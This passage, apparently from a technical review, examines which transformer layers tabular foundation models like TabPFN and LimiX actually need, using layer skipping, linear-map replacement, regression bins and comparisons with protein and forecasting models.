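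| Model | Layers in the main stack | Parameters | Normalisation | Processing before the main stack | Damage from skipping early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 12 | 25.8 million | Post-norm | Simple | Larger |
| TabPFN v2 | 12 | 7.2 million | Post-norm | Simple | Larger |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 24 | 10.7 million | Post-norm | Simple | Larger |
| LimiX-16M | 12 | 16.5 million | Pre-norm | Simple | Larger |
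| LimiX-2M | 12 | 2.4 million | Post-norm | More extensive | Smaller |
| TabICL | 12 | 27.1 million | Pre-norm | More extensive | Smaller |

These sizes are typical. Most tabular foundation models have between 2 and about 50 million parameters, though one called TabFM has 1.6 billion.

Skipping an early layer did the most damage, while skipping a middle or later layer, including the last, did little or none. The pattern was the same on six other datasets with more than two classes.

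The growth of the residual stream in pre-norm models, an explanation that comes from language models, can't be the only reason a transformer can spare its later layers. In the small language models that Sun, Song and colleagues trained, the later layers were dispensable with pre-norm but critical with post-norm. The three TabPFN models use post-norm, yet their later layers are the dispensable ones.

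Swapping layers harmed the tabular models, especially TabPFN v2, more than it usually harms language models. *When Does Depth Help?* tested shuffling on TabPFN-3, a newer 24-layer model. Reversing the layers lowered its average accuracy from 0.806 to 0.682, which was slightly less harmful than shuffling them, whereas reversing had been more harmful than shuffling in Llama 2 7B. Running a single layer twice was mostly harmless in the tabular models and slightly improved LimiX-16M and TabPFN v1.

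The earlier *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2025) found that the early layers mattered most in TabPFN v1 and TabICL, but that several middle layers also appeared essential in TabPFN v2. That study used 15 tasks and split each dataset into labelled and new rows only once. The later study used the same 15 tasks with repeated splits and added 34 tasks with at most 500 rows each. Skipping layers generally did more harm on the original 15, which have between 748 and 10,000 rows. Because the later average includes many small datasets, it may understate the importance of the middle layers.

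### Good rankings, poor decisions

ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it can be high even when the model's decisions are bad. If a model gives two positive cases probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and two negative cases 0.2 and 0.1, its ROC-AUC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5 it labels all four negative, so its balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that it labels correctly, is only 50 percent.

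Balef and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they applied a model's own decoder to the stream at different depths. From the middle layers onwards, its ROC-AUC was about as high as that of decoders trained separately for each layer, but its balanced accuracy was still much lower and jumped noticeably in later layers. In TabPFN 2.5, most of the model's certainty also came from the final layers.

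Skipping the last layer means applying the decoder to the previous layer's output. This can make the model's decisions worse even if the ROC-AUC, which measures only ranking, stays the same. The finding that tabular classifiers hardly need their last layer is therefore well supported for ranking, but less so for probabilities and threshold-based decisions.

### When the input arrives better prepared

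The two models that depend less on their first layers process their input more before the main stack begins. TabICL runs its input through six small transformer layers, three that process each column and three that combine the columns of each row, so its first layer in these experiments is the seventh transformer layer that the data pass through. LimiX-2M uses radial basis functions, which describe a number by how close it is to a set of reference values.

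Balef and colleagues conclude that the early layers of the other models mainly convert the input into a form the later layers can use, much as the first layers of a language model seem to do.

The comparison of the two LimiX models supports this account, because LimiX-16M lacks the radial basis functions and needs its first few layers more. But each layer of LimiX-16M also has three attention steps and three feed-forward networks, compared with two and one in LimiX-2M, and skipping a layer of the larger model removes about seven times as many parameters. Normalisation is a less likely explanation, since TabICL uses pre-norm like LimiX-16M but is robust like LimiX-2M. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without the extra processing.

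### Recovery after a missing layer

To see whether later layers make up for a missing one, Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer on artificial tables, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then skipped a layer and measured the ROC-AUC after each remaining one. For example, if skipping layer 5 lowers the score after layer 6 from 0.85 to 0.80, but the score after layer 8 is 0.86 with or without layer 5, the later layers have made up for the missing one.

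Skipping the first layer usually caused a lasting drop in the score. When a middle or later layer was skipped, the score often dipped and then recovered, most clearly in TabPFN v2. The researchers take this self-repair as evidence that the layers' functions overlap.

However, the dip is hard to interpret. The decoders were trained on the stream of an intact model, so a low score just after a skip may mean that the stream has changed form rather than lost information. Later layers could then improve the score by restoring the usual form. The test also can't distinguish compensation from duplicated work, because the researchers didn't hold the later layers' outputs at their normal values.

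### Replacing layers with a linear map

Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested whether a much simpler calculation could take the place of several layers. They removed a run of consecutive layers and put a linear map in the gap. If H is the matrix of vectors entering the first missing layer, and H′ the matrix of vectors that normally leave the last missing layer, they chose the matrix W and the vector b that minimise

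|H′ − (HW + b)|² + λ|W|².

The first term measures how badly the map imitates the missing layers. The second penalizes large entries in W to reduce overfitting. The researchers fitted the map separately for each dataset, using at most 500 positions and no labels beyond those already in the model's input. For each number of layers removed, they chose the run whose replacement changed the output probabilities least, measured by KL divergence.

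Across eight models and 171 datasets, replacing half of the layers lowered ROC-AUC by a median of at most 0.002 in each model. The table gives average ROC-AUC on one collection of up to 56 datasets. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Intact | Half the layers replaced by a map | All but one replaced by a map | All but one skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.777 | 0.521 |
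| TabPFN-3 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.866 |
| TabICL | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.773 |
| TabDPT | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.887 | 0.497 |
| TabFM | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.710 |
| Orion-MSP | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.886 | 0.770 |
| Orion-Bix | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.883 | 0.737 |
| LimiX-16M | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.857 | 0.510 |

Skipping all but one layer, without a linear map to replace them, reduced three models to chance accuracy and badly damaged most of the others. The skipped layers therefore changed the residual stream in a way that the rest of the model depended on, but a linear map could reproduce most of that change.

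Part of the reason may be that attention in tabular models is unusually even. If a layer gave every labelled row the same weight, every new row would receive the same average vector, and b could supply it. The entropy of attention averaged 81 to 95 percent of its maximum in the tabular models that Cannistraci and Vogt examined, but ranged from 16 to 62 percent in the language model Qwen3-4B. Attention in the tabular models still wasn't completely even, and the rows that received the most weight changed from layer to layer.

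### The map copies work that the layers have done

A linear map may reproduce what the layers do on one table without being able to do their job on another. Suppose the layers work out from one table's labelled rows that risk depends on debt minus income, and add this difference to each row's vector. The addition is linear, so a map fitted to the layers' inputs and outputs can reproduce it. In another table, risk might depend on age plus blood pressure. The layers could find that rule too, but the map fitted to the first table would be useless. Finding the rule is the harder part, and the researchers had to run the full model on each table before they could fit its map.

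Cannistraci and Vogt tested this by fitting a map on one dataset and using it on another. Between MIMIC-III and eICU, two hospital datasets with the same columns and the same outcome, a map for half of TabICL's layers transferred well. The median loss was 0.004, compared with 0.003 for a map fitted on the target dataset and 0.053 for skipping the layers. Transfer was worse between datasets from the same field with different columns:

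| Treatment of half the layers | TabPFN-3 | TabICL | TabDPT | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map fitted on the same dataset | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Map borrowed from another dataset | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Skipped | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.011 |

The figures are median losses in ROC-AUC. In TabPFN-3 and TabICL, a borrowed map reduced the loss, so some of the missing computation was common to many tables. In TabFM, a borrowed map was no better than no map. The last row shows that skipping half the layers is much less harmful than skipping all but one.

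Many of the model's layers may be redundant only for tables that the full model has already processed. A short calculation can replace those layers on such a table, but the model may still need them to find the right calculation for a new one.

### The last half compared with the layers before it

In two of their comparisons, the researchers fixed the map's position in advance. In one, the map replaced the last half of the stack, so the decoder read its output directly. In the other, they kept the first layer and replaced the same number of layers immediately after it. The table gives the average loss in ROC-AUC and, in brackets, the share of datasets where the loss exceeded 0.01.

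| Model | Last half replaced | Layers after the first replaced |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.003 (13%) | 0.007 (26%) |
| TabICL | 0.004 (17%) | 0.008 (27%) |
| TabDPT | 0.006 (23%) | 0.009 (31%) |
| TabFM | 0.006 (13%) | 0.007 (23%) |
| Orion-MSP | 0.002 (7%) | 0.012 (33%) |
| Orion-Bix | 0.001 (4%) | 0.005 (20%) |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.029 (64%) | 0.124 (79%) |

In every model, replacing the last half reduced performance less than replacing the first half. TabPFN v2 lost the most by far, which fits an earlier finding by Balef and colleagues. TabPFN v1 and TabICL could make fairly good predictions from intermediate layers with their usual decoder, but TabPFN v2 needed a separately trained one. Its usual decoder seems to depend more on the form that the last layers give the stream.

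### Why some models have one critical layer

Cannistraci and Vogt also replaced one layer at a time with a linear map, on eight medical datasets. In six of the models, no replacement changed the average ROC-AUC by more than 0.007. TabPFN v2 and LimiX-16M each had one critical layer (layer 0 and layer 3, respectively). Replacing any other layer lowered the ROC-AUC by at most 0.043 in TabPFN v2 and 0.009 in LimiX-16M.

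Six of the eight models first combine the columns into one vector per row, so attention in the main stack only has to compare rows. TabPFN v2 and LimiX-16M keep separate vectors for the columns of each row, and their layers move information both between rows and between columns. Cannistraci and Vogt infer that most of the computation that a linear map can't approximate happens in the one critical layer.

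The design of the map may contribute to this result. In TabPFN v2 and LimiX-16M, the researchers fitted a separate map for each column because a single shared map worked much worse. Separate maps can't carry information from one column to another, so a layer that mostly does this would be hard to replace with them, even if a more general linear map could replace it. The other models don't have this problem because each row's vector already combines its columns.

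The critical layer is not necessarily the best single layer to keep. TabPFN v2's critical layer is its first, but the model lost an average of 0.281 in ROC-AUC with only that layer and a map, compared with 0.071 with only its last layer. LimiX-16M lost 0.230 with its first layer and 0.034 with its last. Cannistraci and Vogt's explanation is that the last layer puts the stream into the form the decoder requires. Most of the other models did slightly better with their first layer than with their last, and TabPFN-3 did about equally well with either.

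This is the clearest sign that the last layer matters in a tabular classifier, but it appears only when nearly all the other layers are gone. Replacing the last layer alone did little harm.

### Cases that still gain from depth

*When Does Depth Help?* offers evidence against the idea that most layers are unnecessary. For each of 72 datasets, the researchers trained a linear reader at each layer of TabPFN-3 on half of the new rows and tested it on the other half. Like the tuned lens, these readers allow for a mismatch between early layers and the model's own decoder. The table compares them with that decoder.

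| Layer | Accuracy with a fitted reader | Accuracy with the model's decoder | Loss with the model's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 0.490 |
| 9 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 0.402 |
| 13 | 84.7% | 84.8% | 0.408 |
| 17 | 84.7% | 85.9% | 0.396 |
| 21 | 84.2% | 86.8% | 0.348 |
| 23 (last) | 85.6% | 87.4% | 0.284 |

With fitted readers, accuracy rises by 3.4 percentage points from layer 2 to the last layer. All but 0.9 points of that gain comes by layer 13, and the remainder is little more than the fluctuation between nearby layers. These results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of depth in general than for the value of the last layers.

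With the model's own decoder, the last two layers raise accuracy by only 0.6 points but reduce the loss by almost a fifth, so they mainly affect the probabilities. In a separate comparison, the loss improved from layer 13 to the end in 58 of the 60 datasets. The fitted readers' loss did not improve over the last layers, so the better probabilities probably come from a closer fit between the stream and the decoder rather than from new information about the rows.

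Accuracy rose most between layer 9 and the last layer on difficult rows, which lie among examples of another class. The model already classified most clearly separated rows correctly by layer 9. The researchers measured difficulty by dividing a row's distance to the nearest row of another class by its distance to the nearest row of its own class, so a lower ratio means a more difficult row.

The extra layers also introduce mistakes. Among the most ambiguous rows, they corrected about 30 percent of the answers that were wrong at layer 9, but made about 17 percent of the right ones wrong. For the most clearly separated rows, the figures were 50 and 4 percent. The ambiguous rows still gained more overall because many more of them were wrong at layer 9. Across 272 datasets, about 12 percent of all predictions had a different class at layer 9 than at the last layer.

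These results are compatible with the small losses that Cannistraci and Vogt measured in the same model. When a map replaced the last half of TabPFN-3, the average loss was 0.003, but 13 percent of datasets lost more than 0.01. An average over many easy rows and datasets can hide a minority that need the extra layers. Large datasets were generally harder for models with only one layer left. Among models that give each row one vector, the largest average loss was 0.128, on monks-2, a dataset in which a logical rule determines each label.

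A low score from a fitted reader may reflect the limited number of labelled rows it was trained on as well as the missing layers. At the last layer of TabPFN-3, where no layers are missing, the fitted reader is still 1.8 points less accurate than the model's decoder. Cannistraci and Vogt likewise found that classifiers trained on intermediate layers lost about 0.02 in ROC-AUC almost regardless of depth.

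### One layer, run six times

If the layers mostly repeat one kind of refinement, a model might need several passes but not several different layers. Balef and colleagues tested this with nanoTabPFN, a small version of TabPFN v2. They trained one model with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times in a row.

The single layer performed clearly worse than the other models when it was run once. It performed almost as well as the six-layer model when it was run repeatedly, with 0.75 million parameters, about 20 percent of the larger model's 3.7 million. The result also held on datasets with more than two classes. Repeating the layer saves memory but not computation, and training took slightly longer, at 69 hours compared with 62. Both models performed worse than TabPFN 2.5, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for the best tabular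 models.

Models that are already trained can't be simplified in the same way. *When Does Depth Help?* took one layer from the trained TabPFN-3 and ran it repeatedly in place of the full stack. Average accuracy on ten datasets was 8.8 points lower than with the original layers, and accuracy on a dataset of vehicle types was 31 points lower. Cannistraci and Vogt also tried repeating the one layer they had kept and found no benefit. As in language models, repetition works much better when the model has been trained with it.

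Cannistraci and Vogt also trained versions of nanoTabPFN with different numbers of layers. On four medical datasets, each with 100 labelled rows and five columns, a six-layer version did as well as a 12-layer one, so the model didn't need all 12 layers for small tables, even during training.

### Is the small number of answers the reason?

A comparison within the tabular models gives only weak evidence that the depth a model needs is linked to the number of classes. When Cannistraci and Vogt kept one layer and a map, balanced accuracy fell further on tasks with three or more classes than on tasks with two, in all eight models. TabICL's fell by 6.4 points with more classes and 3.2 points with two. But guessing scores 50 percent with two classes and at most 33 percent with more, so accuracy can also fall further when there are more classes. TabICL lost 12 percent of its lead over guessing with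 two classes and between 8 and 13 percent with more. TabPFN v2 and LimiX-16M still lost a larger share with more classes. The tasks also used different datasets, and the experiment removed nearly all the layers instead of only the last.

Another explanation is that TabPFN's decoder may be able to do some of the final conversion that happens in a language model's last layer. A language model's decoder is a single matrix, and Men and colleagues suggested that the last feed-forward network of Llama 2 7B is effectively part of the token classifier. The decoders of the TabPFN models up to version 2.5 contain two matrices, like a small feed-forward network. In TabPFN v2, the decoder has about a quarter as many parameters as one layer.

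TabPFN-3 has a different kind of decoder, which allows up to 160 classes. It compares each new row with the labelled rows, gives similar ones more weight, and adds up the weights for each class. It therefore doesn't need separate parameters for each class, so extra classes may require less of its last layer than they would in a model that does.

Tabular classifiers also differ from language models in size, training data and how they read their input, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of outputs. Some regression versions of the tabular models allow a closer comparison, because they have nearly the same design as the classifiers but choose among thousands of numerical bins.

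## Does a large number of output bins make the last layer critical?

A regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, instead of a class. Balef and colleagues repeated their layer experiments on the four of their six models that can do regression: TabPFN v2, TabPFN 2.5, LimiX-2M and LimiX-16M. They used six datasets, each with fewer than 100 columns and fewer than 10,000 rows. In both LimiX models, disturbing the early layers again did the most harm, while disturbing the middle and later layers did little harm. In both TabPFN models, however, the last layer was important too.

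Balef and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's final layers may be more critical because its regression decoder has to distinguish up to 5,000 numerical bins, each covering a narrow range of values. They compare this to residual sharpening in language models, but they did not vary the number of bins to test the idea. A short calculation shows how a large number of bins could have this effect. But TabPFN and LimiX differ in more than their outputs, and the forecasting model Chronos-2 has a critical last layer without using bins.

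### How bins turn regression into classification

The simplest regression decoder outputs one number. TabPFN instead divides the range of possible values into K bins, gives each bin a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax, as if the bins were classes. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFN v2 in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They chose bins so that the model could predict a whole distribution, including one with two peaks. Suppose that a used car sells for about 2,000 euros if it has been in an accident and 10,000 if it hasn't, and that the table doesn't record accidents. A single prediction of 6,000 would be wrong in both cases, but with bins the model can give both prices a high probability.

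The training loss is also the one used for classification. *Multitask-Informed Prior for In-Context Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) describes it as the cross-entropy between a target distribution p over the bins and the model's distribution q:

−Σ p_k ln q_k.

If the target puts all its probability in one bin, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave that bin, just as it is for the right token in a language model. The loss doesn't depend on where the remaining probability went, whether to the next bin or to the far end of the range.

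To get a single prediction, the model averages over the bins. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, give the formulas for the predicted value ŷ and its variance:

ŷ = Σ p_k μ_k

σ² = Σ p_k [ v_k + (μ_k − ŷ)² ].

Here p_k is the model's probability for bin k, μ_k is the average value in the bin, and v_k is the variance of the values in it. Suppose three bins have average values of 100, 200 and 300 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The prediction is 10 + 140 + 60 = 210. If each bin is 100 wide and values are spread evenly inside it, v_k is about 833, the total variance is about 3,733 and the standard deviation is about 61.

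According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later TabPFN model, the model's classifier and regressor share all their architectural settings except those of the decoder. The regressor's decoder has two layers and 5,000 outputs.

### How much confidence 5,000 outputs require

With K output bins, as with a vocabulary of K tokens, the right bin needs a logit lead of ln(9(K − 1)) to get 90 percent of the probability if the other K − 1 bins have equal logits. The table gives this lead for different values of K, and the right bin's probability if skipping a layer reduces the lead by 2 or by a tenth.

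| Possible outputs | Lead needed for 90% | Probability after losing 2 from the lead | Probability after losing a tenth of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 55% | 88% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 55% | 85% |
| 5,000 | 10.7 | 55% | 76% |
| 50,000 | 13.0 | 55% | 71% |

By this measure, a regressor with 5,000 bins is much closer to a language model than to a classifier with ten classes. But losing a fixed amount of the lead does the same harm whatever the number of outputs. More outputs make a layer more important only if they also increase its contribution to the lead, for example because each layer supplies a fixed share of it.

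Even then, the calculation doesn't show why the last layer in particular would be critical. If every layer supplied a tenth of the lead, losing any of them would have the same direct effect. The last layer would become critical only if it supplied much of the extra lead, or if later layers could make up for the loss of the others. In the regression models, performance usually recovered after Balef and colleagues skipped a middle or later layer. No layer comes after the last one to make up for its loss, but this is true of both LimiX and TabPFN.

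### Why squared error shows damage that rankings hide

Lost confidence matters in regression because the prediction is an average over all the bins. Suppose that the right value is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model puts 90 percent of its probability at 0.9 and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over the whole scale, which has an average of 0.5. The prediction is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

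In the same way, a right value of 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.14, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Every prediction moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so their order doesn't change and Spearman's rank correlation is still 1. But the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference from the right value, rises from 0 to 0.033 for these three rows. If the model's confidence falls to 76 percent, as in the table, the prediction for 0.9 falls to about 0.80 and the RMSE rises to 0.080, while the rank correlation stays at 1.

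Balef and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read predictions from successive layers of the regression models. Rank correlation levelled off before the final layers, while RMSE, their main measure for regression, kept improving. They conclude that the final layers mostly improve calibration and add little new information about the rows. This result would be expected if those layers removed leftover probability.

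The pattern is weak evidence for the role of bins, though. Balef and colleagues describe it for the regression models in general, so it can't explain why only the TabPFN models need their last layer. A decoder that outputs a single number could also produce the pattern. If its predictions were all 10 percent too low until the last layer corrected them, the ranking would be right early, before the RMSE improved.

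Squared error and rank correlation can also favour different intact models. Han and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating a function from a few known points, in 87 comparisons (29 test functions, each with 10, 30 and 100 inputs). The Gaussian process had a significantly lower RMSE in 40 of them and TabPFN in 37. By Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, the Gaussian process was significantly better in 33 and TabPFN in 52. TabPFN therefore did better against the Gaussian process at ordering values than at estimating them exactly. A pull towards the middle in its predictions could cause this, but so could many other kinds of error.

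### What the calculation leaves out

The largest simplification is treating the bins as unrelated classes. Confusing two neighbouring bins hardly changes the prediction, whereas a model that confuses two tokens may write the wrong word. Most real quantities are also too noisy to predict to within one part in 5,000, so a good model should spread its probability over many neighbouring bins.

Suppose that g neighbouring bins are equally likely and should hold 90 percent of the probability between them. The lead each of them needs over the remaining bins is

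ln(9(K − g)/g).

With 5,000 bins and g = 500, the lead is ln 81, or 4.4, the same as for a classifier with ten classes. With g = 50 it is 6.8. Cutting every bin in half would double both K and g and leave the lead unchanged. The lead therefore depends on how precisely the data allow the model to predict, and it is 10.7 only when the model can identify a single bin. If the bin explanation is right, the last layer should matter most on datasets with very predictable targets.

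Some analyses of TabPFN's output don't use the full resolution either. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) divides the probability of each TabPFN 2.5 bin by the bin's width to get a density, smooths it, and evaluates it at 200 evenly spaced points.

The other simplification is that the leftover probability is the same size for every row and evenly spread. If its size varies, the ranking can change. Suppose one row's correct value is 0.9 and the model gives it 60 percent probability, while another row's correct value is 0.8 and the model gives it 95 percent. The predictions are 0.74 and about 0.79, so the order is reversed. If the leftover probability stays close to the correct value, it has little effect on the prediction. Moving 10 percent of the probability by 0.02 changes the prediction by only 0.002.

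### Does LimiX output a single number?

If LimiX's regression decoder outputs one number, there is no leftover probability on other bins for the last layer to remove, which would explain why the LimiX models can do without that layer. The decoder parameter counts that Balef and colleagues list fit a single output exactly.

The sizes of the attention matrices imply that the residual stream has 96 entries in LimiX-2M and 192 in LimiX-16M. If each decoder has two layers, like TabPFN's, and the vector between them is four times as wide as the stream, each output needs one weight per entry of that vector, plus a constant. That would be 385 parameters per output in LimiX-2M and 769 in LimiX-16M.

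| | LimiX-2M | LimiX-16M |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of either decoder | 37,248 | 148,224 |
| Whole classification decoder | 41,098 | 155,914 |
| Remainder for classification | 3,850 = 10 × 385 | 7,690 = 10 × 769 |
| Whole regression decoder | 38,401 | 150,529 |
| Remainder for regression | 1,153 = 385 + 768 | 2,305 = 769 + 1,536 |

The classification decoder has exactly enough parameters for its ten outputs. The regression decoder has enough for one output and a normalisation step, which needs a scale and a shift for each entry (2 × 384 = 768 and 2 × 768 = 1,536). With the same design, 5,000 outputs would need about 1.9 million parameters in LimiX-2M, 50 times as many as its whole regression decoder has.

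The single-number output is still only inferred. *LimiX* (2025), the developers' report, describes "calibrated distributional predictions at the output head" for masked cells, and one number can't represent a distribution. The phrase may refer to classification, or to a third decoder that fills in missing values in other columns. The same arithmetic gives that decoder two outputs, which could be a value and its uncertainty.

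If the inference is right, the comparison is between models with bins and models without them, so it provides little evidence about whether the number of bins matters. In the example above, a leftover probability of 10 percent moves a prediction from 0.9 to 0.86 whether the scale has 50 bins or 5,000.

### Other differences between TabPFN and LimiX

The two families also differ in training. LimiX trains on artificial tables with 10 to 40 percent of the cells hidden and learns to fill them in, so any column can be the target. The same layers serve classification, regression and the filling in of missing values, so the last layer has to produce a stream that suits three decoders. This may prevent it from specialising in any one of them. TabPFN 2.5 and TabPFN-3 have separate parameters for regression, so their last layers can adapt fully to the bins.

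Normalisation is another possible cause. Sun, Song and colleagues found that deep layers were dispensable in a small pre-norm language model but critical in a post-norm one. The TabPFN models use post-norm and LimiX-16M uses pre-norm. Balef and colleagues list LimiX-2M as post-norm, which would rule out normalisation as the whole explanation, but *LimiX* describes the family as pre-norm without making an exception for the smaller model. If that description is right, normalisation separates the two families as well as the output format does. But post-norm alone can't make the last layer critical, because the TabPFN classifiers also use it and can rank cases well without their last layer.

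### The effect of changing the metric

In the closest available comparison, skipping the last layer had little effect on TabPFN's classifiers but a noticeable effect on its regressors, which have nearly the same design. This supports the bin explanation more directly than the contrast with LimiX does.

But the two tasks were also scored differently. Balef and colleagues scored classification mainly by ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on calibration, and regression by RMSE, which does. In TabPFN 2.5, the final layers supply most of the model's certainty even in classification, where it has only ten outputs. Those layers may have the same function in both tasks, with the effect of removing them showing up only in the regression score. This argument is less convincing for TabPFN v2, where the final layers had less effect on certainty in classification.

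Balef and colleagues scored TabPFN and LimiX in the same way on the same datasets, so a change of metric can't explain the difference between them. Bins would explain both why TabPFN's regressors differ from its classifiers and why they differ from LimiX. Without bins, the two differences would probably need separate explanations. This favours the bin explanation, but the evidence comes from only four models in two families.

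Another experiment suggests that regression doesn't require a last layer with its own parameters. Balef and colleagues repeated their experiment for regression with nanoTabPFN, the small open-source version of TabPFN v2, and again one layer run six times did about as well as six different layers. The sixth pass could still have a different effect from the first, because it receives a different input, and the result doesn't show how well the model would work without that pass.

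### Protein models, with about 20 outputs

Protein language models predict amino acids much as other language models predict tokens, but there are only about 20 standard amino acids. If a large number of possible outputs makes the last layer critical, these models should be able to work without theirs. *From Words to Amino Acids* covers 26 protein language models from seven families.

The study skipped layers, but its method can't measure how important the last one is. The researchers skipped a layer at some positions in the protein and measured the effect only at others. The change can reach other positions only through attention in later layers, and no layer comes after the last. The measured effect of skipping the last layer is therefore always zero, even if the model can't predict anything without it.

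Another part of the study came closer to testing this. The researchers used the logit lens after every layer to predict the effects of mutations, and compared the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. Reading predictions from the second-to-last layer is equivalent to skipping the last one. In most of the larger models, the scores improved little over the final layers, and in the largest ProGen2 models they hardly changed after the first half of the network. ESM3, which also takes a protein's structure and function as input, was an exception and made most of its gains in the later layers.

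These results mostly fit the bin explanation, but the score is Spearman's rank correlation, which can miss damage to calibration. Also, most of the models predict a mutation's effect from the difference between the log probabilities of the new and original amino acids. The softmax denominator cancels out, as in multiple-choice scoring, so probability that shifts to the other 18 amino acids doesn't affect the prediction.

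Late layers do seem to adjust confidence in these models. With a tuned lens, the most likely amino acid often settled well before the last layer, while the probabilities kept moving closer to those of the full model. For ESM3 and DPLM2 with protein structure as input, the probabilities came from an ordinary logit lens instead. So late layers can refine confidence without thousands of possible outputs, though this may matter less to the final result when there are few.

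### A forecasting model with a critical last layer but no bins

Chronos-2 is a transformer that predicts future values of a time series, such as next week's electricity demand, from past ones. It has 12 layers and about 120 million parameters. Its decoder outputs quantiles directly, without a softmax over bins. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability, such as 90% for the 0.9 quantile.

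Luc, Lemonnier and Redko (2026), in *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining*, wanted to make Chronos-2 cheaper to run by removing a layer. They first measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. For layers 0 to 10 it was between 0.85 and 0.96, but for layer 11, the last, it was 0.576, which corresponds to a turn of about 55 degrees. They then removed three of the layers one at a time, without retraining, and tested the model on six forecasting tasks:

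| Layer removed | Cosine similarity | Skill of the median forecast | Skill across nine quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 0.954 | 9.2% | 28.4% |
| 6 | 0.963 | 10.2% | 28.7% |
| 11 (last) | 0.576 | −47.3% | −63.1% |

Skill is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a simple forecast that repeats the previous season. Without its last layer, Chronos-2's median forecast had a skill of about −47 percent, meaning its error was about 47 percent higher than the simple forecast's. Removing either middle layer made almost no difference.

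This true skipping test shows that a last layer can be critical without thousands of bins. A likely reason is that the last layer puts the stream into the form the decoder was trained on, as Men and colleagues proposed for Llama 2 7B. The large change in direction fits this explanation, but Luc and colleagues did not train a new decoder for the second-to-last layer, so they can't tell whether the damage comes from a mismatch in form or from missing computation. Both of their scores also depend on the predicted values, so the test doesn't show whether the model could still rank outcomes correctly.

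LimiX probably also outputs numbers without a softmax, yet it can do without its last layer. So the absence of bins doesn't determine whether the last layer matters. Some other difference between LimiX and Chronos-2 must be responsible, and they differ in training, design and tasks.

### Forecasting models with bins

The original Chronos is a better match for TabPFN's regressors. It scales each value in a series and assigns it to one of 4,096 bins, then predicts future bins the way a language model predicts tokens. If thousands of bins make a last layer critical, Chronos's last layer should be critical too, but the studies of its layers did not remove that one.

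Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, compared the streams at different depths in Chronos and in two models without such bins, MOMENT and Moirai. They found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar streams and skipped all but the first and last layer of each block, which made the models up to 52 percent faster with little loss of accuracy. This rule never removes the final layer of a stack, because that layer can't lie between two others in a block.

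Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *The Few Govern the Many*, also began by comparing layers by the change in the stream and the similarity of the attention heads. They then removed the layers that seemed least important from eight forecasting systems, including Chronos, and fine-tuned what was left. The four models trained specifically on time series kept an average of about 27 percent of their layers and usually forecast as well as before or better. But the researchers exempted the first and last layers, because those layers connect the series to the model's internal vectors. Their results show that most of the layers in between are dispensable after fine-tuning.

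In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) made smaller changes to Chronos-T5-Large, the largest version. Its 24 encoder layers read the past values, and its 24 decoder layers then produce the forecast. (Here the decoder is half of the transformer, not just the final map to the bins.) Mishra trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break the stream into separate features, and removed features from three encoder layers. Mishra measured the effect with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a predicted distribution with the actual outcome (lower is better). Removing 64 features raised the score from 2.61 to 25.32 at layer 11, but lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73 at layer 23, the last encoder layer.

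The stream from layer 23 goes to the decoder layers, and the bin probabilities come from the last of those, which Mishra did not alter. So this result is not evidence that the last layer is dispensable despite the 4,096 bins. The result for layer 23 is also hard to interpret. Removing any one feature there made the forecast worse, by 3.73 on average, but removing 64 together made it better. In a larger test of 200 single features, every removal did almost the same damage, between about 2.3 and 2.4 in nearly all cases. This may be because each removal also replaced the layer's output with the autoencoder's imperfect copy of it, which would add a similar error every time.
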